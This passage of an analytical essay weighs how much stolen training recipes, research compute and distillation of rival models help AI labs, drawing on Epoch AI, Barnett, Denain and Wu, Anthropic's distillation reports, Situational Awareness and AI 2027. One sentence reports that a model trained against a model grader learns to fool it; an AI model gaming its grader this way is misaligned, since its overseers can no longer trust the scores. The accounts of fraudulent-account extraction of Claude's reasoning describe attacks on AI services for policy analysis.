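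If so, reinforcement learning draws on abilities the model gained in pretraining, and a lab with a weak base model has less to draw on. Some evidence points the other way. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the original's 16 attempts. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, since an approach that a model uses once in 50 attempts will be missing from 16 attempts about 72 percent of the time. On a type of puzzle that the Qwen model had rarely solved, training also raised the share it could solve within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 percent.

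Neither study provides much evidence about runs ten or a hundred times larger. Cheng and colleagues found that their fitted curves predicted mathematics scores reliably up to about twice the compute, but that reliability varied in other subjects. The longest extrapolation by Khatri and colleagues was a little under threefold.

### Ten times more, and again

The early runs used little compute because labs had only begun to scale the method. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Labs disclose so little about reinforcement learning that Epoch AI could not work out a growth trend. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, points out that most of the compute goes to generating attempts, so this training needs the same kind of capacity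 as serving users.

If DeepSeek followed the same path from R1, which took 147,000 chip-hours, the first tenfold increase would take about half the chip-hours of V3's whole training run, or a month on V3's 2,048 chips. A second tenfold increase would take more than five times V3's chip-hours, or about ten months on the same chips. A leader with ten times as many chips would need one month. Knowing the method was enough for the first step, when compute hardly mattered, but it is worth less at each later step.

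The flattening curve works in the other direction, narrowing the gap between the leader and the rival. Suppose B is 1, the leader's compute is ten times M and the rival's is M. The leader has made 91 percent of the possible gain and the rival 50 percent. After both increase their compute tenfold, the leader is at 99 percent and the rival at 91 percent. If the ceiling stayed where it was, the rival would nearly catch up with a tenth of the leader's compute.

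But the formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A leader can raise the ceiling with a larger base model, and can buy or build more problems with automatic checks, known as reinforcement learning environments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions on data, including these environments. Stolen environments would help a small lab, but a stolen recipe without them, or without a good base model, would only get it to a lower ceiling sooner.

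### Knowing that it works and knowing how

Other labs might have copied o1 so quickly simply because they knew it existed. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the idea that more runners broke that barrier once one of them had shown it could be done. When one lab makes a breakthrough, others stop doubting it's possible and put serious effort into repeating it. Epoch AI's other example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months of its release, with limited public information.

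DeepSeek had published GRPO months before o1 came out, and Epoch AI notes that it had developed most of the other ingredients during 2024, so nobody can tell how much longer R1 would have taken without o1. The four months between o1 and R1 show how quickly a well-prepared lab with a strong base model can follow. A lab without either advantage would probably have taken much longer.

The news also left out what didn't work. DeepSeek tried a tree search like those in chess programs, but abandoned it because text has far more possible next moves than chess and the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. It also decided against using a model to grade the reasoning, because over a long run the model being trained learns to fool the grader. Anyone who had seen OpenAI's notes could have skipped whichever of these approaches OpenAI had already tried and rejected.

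After DeepSeek published its recipe, the imitators grew from a few well-funded labs to include many small teams, which is good evidence that a recipe is worth more than knowing that something is possible. But many of those teams failed to improve their models, and Khatri and colleagues found that the published recipes of DeepSeek, MiniMax and the French company Mistral all had lower performance ceilings than their own recipe. Most of the components of that recipe already existed, but Khatri and colleagues used nearly three times as many chip-hours as R1 had needed, on newer chips, to find out which ones to combine.

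## Thirty-six techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3: what discovery costs and theft saves

A developer that steals a finished recipe can skip most experiments of this kind. The theft is worth at most the skipped experiments if the developer could have found the same techniques itself, and at most the gain from the techniques if it could never have found them.

Outsiders can't easily see how much compute a lab uses to discover a technique. Barnett (2025) calls his paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the first empirical study of the question. He works at MIRI and is interested in whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting compute.

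### Adding up the experiments

Barnett counted 36 pretraining techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those that Meta and DeepSeek carried over from earlier models. He started from models because a much-cited technique may never be used in a strong one. His list covers architecture, training procedures, ways of preparing text, scaling laws, and software that spreads a model over many chips.

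For each technique, he estimated the total FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the researchers' chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Most of those nine change how chips share the work without changing the result, so nobody had to train a whole model to check its quality. But a test could take many chips for a short time. For PTD-P, which splits a model across chips in three ways at once, researchers used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

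The Transformer was one of the techniques that took the least compute to discover. All the experiments in the 2017 paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, whose eight chips together ran at less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. An H100 at top speed could repeat them in 11 hours. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of one, took the most compute. Meta researchers published it in 2024, and their experiments took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much as the Transformer's. The same H100 would need 12 years to repeat them.

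The compute used to discover a technique is a poor guide to its value. The Transformer gave the largest single gain in the accounting by Gundlach and colleagues, yet only three techniques with a measurable FLOP count took less compute to discover. Someone who stole it in early 2017 would have saved almost no compute on the experiments in the Transformer paper, though perhaps a lot on whatever its inventors had tried before.

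### Half the list under a tight cap

The compute used to develop a new technique, measured in FLOP, grew about 2.5-fold a year (confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding the nine techniques that used almost none. The speed of the hardware grew about 2.1-fold a year. Chip speed per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 techniques researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. If nobody could use more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, they could still have developed about half. A limit of eight H100s per developer gives about the same share. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough chips already. He thinks his method overstates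 the effect of a cap, since researchers could run their chips for longer or waste less compute.

It may understate the effect. The techniques that survive are mostly old, and seven of the eight from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP each, far above the GPT-2 line. The hardware result is also incomplete, because the original papers gave enough detail to estimate the hardware for only 23 of the 36 techniques. The 13 missing techniques include nine of the eleven that took the most compute, and those nine probably ran on many chips.

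If the trends continue to 2028, the median technique whose compute use can be measured will take about 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop. That is half as many chips as DeepSeek had for V3 and more than a quarter of the FLOP in V3's final run. A lab of DeepSeek's 2024 size would have enough compute to develop a few such techniques a year. Barnett notes that a cap at this level might slow progress, though it would still be 10 to 100 times below what the largest developers used for training in 2025.

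His figures are also a lower bound on what researchers spent. They leave out failed ideas, the earlier work that a paper built on, and most later tests at larger scale. They cover only pretraining techniques that open developers used and described.

### Where a research budget goes

Whole budgets give one measure of how much the papers leave out. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses figures from MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs from the FLOP used to train its released models, allowing for uncertain chip prices and for chips running well below top speed. For OpenAI, they used an earlier estimate for 2024.

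| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs | Largest possible increase in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | 10.4x |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 percent | 4.4x |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million | 12.3 percent | 8.1x |

The last column, calculated by division, gives the increase if a company moved every dollar into final runs, the most that a perfect stolen recipe could free up.

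The OpenAI row is rough because it comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which projected the last quarter. Epoch AI also guessed that a $1 billion research expense, which OpenAI had spread over several years, represented $2 billion of spending in 2024. The MiniMax share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost is anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, similar to the others.

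The five techniques on Barnett's list that DeepSeek developed itself took about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP in the published experiments, or roughly 15 percent of V3's final run. The three companies in the table, however, spent between 3 and 9 times as much on other work as on their final runs. This compares different companies, and FLOP with dollars, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it. Most of the spending on discovery probably never appears in a paper, and a thief avoids that unreported spending.

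The pattern seems to hold at the frontier. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2025 at $9 billion, although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on training, research and its own use of Claude. The filing doesn't split that spending between experiments and final runs.

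### Ten units and a perfect recipe

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival has 10 units of compute a year and uses 7 for experiments and 3 for its final training run. It steals the leader's complete recipe, with settings that work the first time, and puts all 10 units into the run, making it 3.3 times as large.

The leader has 100 units and divides them the same way, so its final run takes 30. That is 10 times the size of the rival's run before the theft and 3 times its size afterwards. The theft also gives the rival better techniques, but the leader already has them, so if their gain is the same at every scale, the gap in effective compute is also 3:1.

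So the saving doesn't close a tenfold gap, and it doesn't last. The following year, the leader spends another 70 units on experiments, while the rival, having run none, still has last year's recipe. At the threefold yearly progress Ho and colleagues estimated, the gap would return to 10:1 after about 13 months. To keep the benefit, the rival has to steal again or resume its own experiments.

### What the thief still has to test

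A rival with a different compute budget has to adjust a stolen recipe before using it. The best model size, amount of training text and strictness of the data filter all depend on how much compute the run will use, and the communication software depends on the chips. In three cases on Barnett's list, a developer took up an idea that others had published and then ran large experiments of its own on it.

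| Idea | Experiments in the first paper | Experiments by the developer that took it up |
|---|---|---|
| How to split compute between model and text | DeepMind (Chinchilla), 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP | Meta (Llama 3), 6.6 × 10^22 |
| Training a model to fill in a missing passage | OpenAI, 6.6 × 10^22 | DeepSeek, 8.6 × 10^22 |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, 3.85 × 10^23 | DeepSeek, 1.7 × 10^23 |

Across the three, the second developer used about 60 percent as much compute as the first. DeepSeek used more compute on the missing-passage method than OpenAI had reported. A thief with the leader's exact settings would need less than someone working from a paper, so 60 percent is probably too high for theft. But the thief would also have to adjust those settings for a smaller run. Meta and DeepSeek didn't have to do this, because they borrowed from papers whose experiments were far smaller than their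 own final runs.

In the invented example, suppose that half of the 7 units went to ideas that failed. The thief skips those and repeats 60 percent of the rest, which takes 2.1 units. That leaves 7.9 units for the final run, a 2.6-fold gain instead of 3.3-fold.

According to Denain and Wu, some of the remaining budget pays for generating synthetic training text and for models that a company never releases, rather than for finding techniques. At OpenAI it also includes "derisking runs", which are rehearsals for the final run. A thief would still have to generate the synthetic text unless it stole that too, and a lab about to spend a year's budget on one run would be foolish to skip the rehearsals.

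How MiniMax and Zhipu AI used their compute suggests that these costs are high. Both could copy from years of published research, including most of the recipe for V3 from late 2024, yet they still spent most of their compute on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that followers still have to run experiments even when the leaders' ideas spread to them. That is reasonable, though the two companies may also have been looking for techniques of their own, and a published recipe leaves out more than a stolen one.

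Denain and Wu looked for the same effect in the share of each company's budget that goes to final runs. A follower that learns what works from the leader should need fewer experiments, so that share should be larger. MiniMax fits this pattern, at least if its video models count, but Zhipu AI's share is similar to OpenAI's. They call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

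### Why a small lab may save more

The invented split of 7 to 3 overstates the share spent on final runs. At Zhipu AI's actual share, a perfect recipe would allow final runs eight times larger. OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs for its models of 2024 and early 2025, 18 times as much as Zhipu AI (about $27 million) and 15 times as much as MiniMax (about $32 million). If Zhipu AI and MiniMax had put their whole research budgets into final runs, OpenAI would have spent only 2.2 and 3.4 times as much as they did. The periods don't match exactly, and OpenAI's spending rose quickly in 2025, so the true gaps are probably wider. The calculation also assumes that a company could gather the chips it used for a year of scattered experiments in one place for a single run. Even so, the leader would lose a large part of its advantage in final runs for as long as the recipe stayed current.

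A given experiment takes the same number of FLOP whoever runs it. The experiments on multi-token prediction used about a tenth as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's final training run and about a hundredth as much as Llama 3.1 405B's. Stealing the result would therefore have saved DeepSeek about ten times as much compute as Meta, relative to the size of their final runs.

A lab with few chips also finds less in the first place. Economists often describe production with a formula that combines two inputs, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research:

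Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in techniques, K is compute and L is the work of researchers. The parameter ρ sets how well compute and researchers can replace each other. When ρ is near 0 they replace each other fairly well, and the further ρ falls below 0, the more the scarcer input limits progress. Economic estimates of ρ, mostly from other industries, run from −1.2 to −0.15, and Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is between −0.2 and 0.

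Davidson uses the formula to ask how fast AI progress could go with more researchers and no more chips, but it can also describe a rival with as many good researchers as the leader and a tenth of the compute. The rival progresses at 32 percent of the leader's pace if ρ is 0, 28 percent if it is −0.2, and 18 percent if it is −1. At those rates, the rival would need between three and five and a half years to make the discoveries the leader makes in one. Davidson stresses that the estimates of ρ are shaky, but the answer doesn't change much across this range. Stealing a recipe therefore gives the rival results it would have needed years to find, which are worth much more than one year's experiment budget.

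### Whether small experiments are enough

That calculation treats all compute as equally useful for research. If small tests were as good as large ones, a lab with little compute could find most techniques itself and would have less reason to steal them. Davidson argues for something close to this. He says research needs experiments, and better techniques reduce the compute each experiment takes. A lab that doubles its training efficiency can train twice as many test models of the same quality on the same chips. A stolen technique would likewise let the thief run more experiments with whatever compute it still uses for them.

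One objection is that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs matter, and that better techniques don't let a lab run more of them. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small tests, and that progress did not slow even as the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, making experiments near that size rare.

The discovery of new techniques could have slowed down even while progress stayed steady. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the progress up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose gains grew with the size of training runs. Epoch AI similarly criticizes models that credit software progress to research effort and leave out the growth of training runs.

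Small tests can also mislead. Some techniques look useless until a model is large. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training to reason would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Other techniques "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. A lab that can run only small tests will therefore miss some good techniques and adopt some bad ones, without being able to tell which. A leading lab's notes on what failed at full scale might be worth as much to that lab as the recipe.

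Josephson objects that the leading labs' "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. He argues that these medium-sized tests, guided by theory and the researchers' taste, are probably large enough to show which techniques will work in a big run. He and Davidson therefore seem to agree that labs don't need constant full-scale runs, but they disagree about how small a test can be and still be useful.

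Barnett's estimates help locate that limit, at least for pretraining. Most of the techniques from 2024 took around 10^23 FLOP, which a hundred H100s running at a third of their top speed would do in about five weeks. Multi-token prediction would take about 320,000 chip-hours, or $640,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than half a percent of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. It is too much for an academic group to spend on one idea, but a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can afford it many times over.

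So for a company of that size, Davidson is mostly right about any single technique, and stealing one gives it little that it couldn't buy. But it can't afford as many attempts as the leader, or the full-scale runs that show which promising ideas still work.

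## Distillation: taking a model's outputs instead of its methods

A developer that can't get the leader's recipe can often still use the leader's finished model. It sends questions to that model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, called the student, on the answers. The student's developer benefits from compute the leader has already used, while the leader can't get the same benefit from its own model's answers, so distillation may help a developer with few chips more than a stolen technique does.

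### Learning from another model's answers

A language model predicts text by giving every possible next word a probability. When Google researchers developed distillation in 2015, they let the student see all of the teacher's probabilities and trained it to match them. For each word of text, training tries to reduce

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. If the teacher gives "closed" 60 percent, "shut" 30 percent and "open" 10 percent, the student learns all three numbers from one example.

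A company can do this with its own models or with an open-weight model whose license allows it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls both of these authorized distillation. A customer of a commercial service usually sees only the words the model chose, but can still train on them, with a loss of −log q(w) for each chosen word. Averaged over many answers, this loss comes to the same sum, so the customer can learn the same thing but needs more text. Epoch AI points out that only the first method is distillation in the strict sense, though most people now use the word for both.

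*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times in November 2026, draws on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents to describe how Chinese developers distill US models. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use from one expensive query.

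The teacher's answers are especially useful to a weak model, because the model can learn from a worked solution even to a problem it always fails in reinforcement learning. Training on R1's outputs improved the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at mathematics far more than DeepSeek's reinforcement learning did.

### What the copier doesn't get

Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) compares distillation with other ways of taking an AI company's secrets. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A thief who copies a model's weights, its trained parameters, needs to move a file of several terabytes. The thief can then use all of the model's capabilities and modify it, without the team, months of research or money that went into it. A secret technique may fit in a single sentence,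 and researchers often carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs.

Toner says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but can't copy a whole model. The copier still needs its own base model, the chips to train it and techniques that work.

Distillation narrows the gap in a way that other techniques don't, because the leader gains nothing at the frontier from its own outputs. In the example of ten units of compute against one, if distillation gives the rival a fourfold gain (an illustrative number), the gap falls from 10:1 to 2.5:1. This works only up to the teacher's level, because the teacher's answers can't show the student how to solve problems that the teacher gets wrong.

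### Copying R1 into smaller models

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which used R1's outputs to train Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Epoch AI compares the models' scores on AIME, MATH (an easier set of competition problems) and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science). Parameter counts here include only the parameters a model uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
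|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The estimated compute saving from distillation depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI interprets the MATH results as a saving of several orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, and the GPQA results as a severalfold saving. MATH probably overstates the students' ability, since even the 7-billion-parameter model scores close to the maximum. GPQA is a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent, so the smallest student's score shows that it has learned very little of the science. Even the 32-billion-parameter student, which does almost as much calculation per token as R1, lost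 9 points on GPQA. It has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters, which leaves it much less room to store facts.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples averaging about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one pass over that much text with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of the compute for DeepSeek-V3's final training run. So the copying itself takes very little compute for any company that already has a good base model.

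Epoch AI found patchy evidence of broader gains. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens. Other parts of its training surely helped too, so distillation saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Neither the saving in data nor the saving in parameters converts neatly into a saving in compute.

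From this, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a lab with little compute gain a broad range of skills with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The saving can be much larger for a lab that wants only a few narrow skills. The estimate seems fair, but the evidence is thin enough that the true figure for broad skills could be two times or eight times.

Distilled models may also do better on tests than in general use. OpenAI's mini models, for example, are often worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by Epoch AI, argues that strong reasoning in many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A copier would therefore still have to build the training environments and pay for the compute.

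### The accusations

Anthropic made the most detailed accusations. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the labs got access through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

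Anthropic made further allegations in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It accused seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. The same story on the site of WDEZ, an American radio station, gives the figure for Alibaba, and Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) gives the figure for Moonshot.

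The last column below is an estimate. It assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert's guess for MiniMax, which may not suit the other labs.

| Accused lab | Disclosed in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot AI | February | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February | Over 13 million | 130 billion |
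| Moonshot AI | September | Over 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba | September | Over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

The two Moonshot figures may overlap. Epoch AI rounds MiniMax's total down to 100 billion tokens, still 25 times the number DeepSeek used in distilling R1. Lambert thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's training after pretraining, and Epoch AI agrees.

DeepSeek's total is less than half the 4 billion tokens of the R1 experiment, but the token count doesn't reflect everything DeepSeek was after. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. It also says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning for finished answers. Other campaigns were meant to generate tens of thousands of new reinforcement learning tasks. Uses like these supply part of what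 Lambert says a copier has to build for itself.

The MiniMax campaign shows how much copiers value the newest model. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Outsiders cannot verify most of Anthropic's account. It says it identified the labs with high confidence from network addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies reported similar activity. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access limits, and that Google had documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In September, OpenAI said that people linked to Moonshot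 had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

### How the accused answered

The White House took up the issue in April, and in July American officials raised it with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that for covert, industrial-scale distillation, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", referring to the American trade blacklist. By September, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), China had publicly rejected the claims and promised countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back its AI industry.

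Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its progress. It told Chinese media that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Others reply that everyone does it. *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Elon Musk's testimony to a federal court that distillation is "standard practice" across the industry. Tom's Hardware repeats a report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used outputs from several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data. American labs also trained on books and web pages without asking their authors. But even if the accused labs behaved no worse than others, the copying could still have helped them.

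### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner was closer to the second view. She told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models and that they had clearly benefited, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main factor in their progress. She considered several other causes, legitimate and illegitimate, at least as important, and warned that focusing the response on distillation could draw effort away from worse threats, such as theft of weights. Even Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, concedes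 that outsiders can't easily measure how much any one campaign helped.

Anthropic also argues that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that export controls don't work, when much of that progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. It adds that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Anthropic competes with these labs and has long supported export controls, so its claims need checking. The first claim has some support, because any estimate of what Chinese labs achieve with few chips should include the compute used to train the models they learned from. The second looks weaker, because training a model like V3 on 100 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, under 1 percent of V3's final run. Advanced chips matter far more for training the base model and for reinforcement learning.

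### Tighter access and its effects

American labs have since made their models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a new Anthropic safeguard that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. As of mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation.

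The safeguards seem to be slowing some Chinese labs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Zhipu AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If only one leading lab withholds its outputs, copiers may just distill another lab's models.

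These reports rest on unnamed sources, but they are some of the best available evidence that copying had some value. They also allow a comparison with the value of chips. Since November 19, an American rule has required a license for overseas data centers that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Moonshot rents much of its compute abroad, and people familiar with the company expect the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

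Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two measures affect different stages of training. Limits on distillation slow improvements to existing models between major releases, while limits on compute slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. GLM-5.5 is a partial exception, since it is a flagship and the safeguards reportedly delayed it before the new rule took effect. Zhipu AI still released GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size.

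ByteDance has more money than most of its Chinese rivals. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. One account says he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Another paraphrases him as saying that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to get ahead.

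## Three assessments of theft: Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and RAND

Distillation gives a copier some of a finished model's abilities. A thief who takes the techniques can train new models with them. Estimates of what this is worth, from writers on AI and national security, range from a hundredfold increase in compute to almost nothing, mostly because the writers assume the thief has different numbers of chips.

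### Worth a cluster ten times larger

*Situational Awareness* (2024) is a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In an essay on spying, he thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without its recipe would do little for China. He worried more about the theft of what he called algorithmic secrets, because labs were already developing the methods that later models would use.

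He estimated that stealing these secrets would be worth "a 10x or more larger cluster" to China. He extrapolated from the pace of progress in algorithms, which he put at about half an order of magnitude (3.2-fold) a year, close to the threefold rate of Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a two-year lead in techniques is worth 10 times the compute and a four-year lead 100 times. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, since the leading labs had stopped publishing and academics were contributing little. By comparison, he guessed that export controls had made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese labs.

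The value of some secrets can't be expressed as a multiple of compute. Aschenbrenner argued that labs were running out of text to train on, and that beyond this "data wall" even a much larger cluster would not produce a better model without a new method. A rival without the method would be stuck. Similarly, in the reinforcement learning experiments of Khatri and colleagues, more compute did not get a recipe with a low ceiling past that ceiling.

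He also gave an example from the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a reactor and reluctantly kept the result secret. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project turned to heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. Fermi's result was valuable because it showed which approach to take, and a lab's notes on failed experiments might do the same.

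Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He was right that reinforcement learning might be the next big method. But DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after o1's release, using a training method DeepSeek had published before o1 came out. This is evidence against his assumption that secrecy alone would keep American labs years ahead.

### The tenfold claim at smaller scales

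Valuing stolen secrets as a multiple of the thief's cluster assumes that the multiple is the same at every scale. The table instead shows what a smaller rival would gain from secrets assumed to be worth a factor of 10 at the leader's scale.

Nobody has measured how the gain from these secrets changes with scale, so the slopes are assumptions. The 25 percent rise is the steeper estimate for mixture of experts, the doubling comes from the example of ten units against one, and the 2.45-fold rise comes from comparing the Transformer with the LSTM.

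| Assumed rise in the gain for each tenfold increase in compute | Gain for a rival with half the leader's compute | With a fifth | With a tenth | With a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant gain) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 percent | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Doubles | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 2.45-fold | 7.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

If a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips, the gap after theft is 10:1 with a constant gain and 20:1 with a doubling gain, as in the example of ten units against one. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, the doubling gain gives the thief about 1.4 years' worth of techniques instead of two.

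His claim that secrets matter more than export controls holds for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, since even the steepest slope gives a gain of 4.1, more than the factor of 3 he attributed to the controls. For a rival with a hundredth of the compute, the claim fails at the two steeper slopes, which both give a gain below 3.

The slope also changes how export controls and secrecy interact. Suppose export controls leave a rival with a third of the chips it would otherwise have. If the gain from stolen secrets is constant, the rival's effective compute falls to a third whether or not it steals anything. If the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, the gain also falls by 28 percent, and the thief's effective compute falls by a factor of 4.2. Chip controls would then make theft less rewarding, so treating controls and secrecy as competing policies is misleading.

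But Aschenbrenner didn't think of China as a small rival. He thought it might build more compute than the United States, because it could more easily supply the electricity for an enormous cluster. A thief with as many chips as the leader gets the full tenfold gain and catches up, however the gain varies with compute. A thief with more chips would gain even more than the owner does from a technique that works better at larger scale. Aschenbrenner's worst case therefore doesn't require the gain to be the same at every scale, but it does require China to have the chips.

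Estimates of Chinese chip production suggest that is unlikely for now. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Chinese labs also import, rent and smuggle chips, so they have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, but they would need far more to match the leading American companies.

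### What the spies get in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast in the form of a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors imagine a leading American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese rival called DeepCent. Several technical supplements support the story, and one of them, *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), covers theft.

Dean, one of the five, measures secrets by the amount of text. He asks whether a lab can stop an attacker from getting a tenth of the most useful 10 kilobytes of information it produced in the past month. Ten kilobytes is about three pages, and a tenth of that is a long paragraph, which a spy could memorize. The weights of a leading model took up about 2 terabytes at the end of 2024. Dean estimates that the weights are around a million times larger than the paragraph, but by his own figures they are two billion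 times larger.

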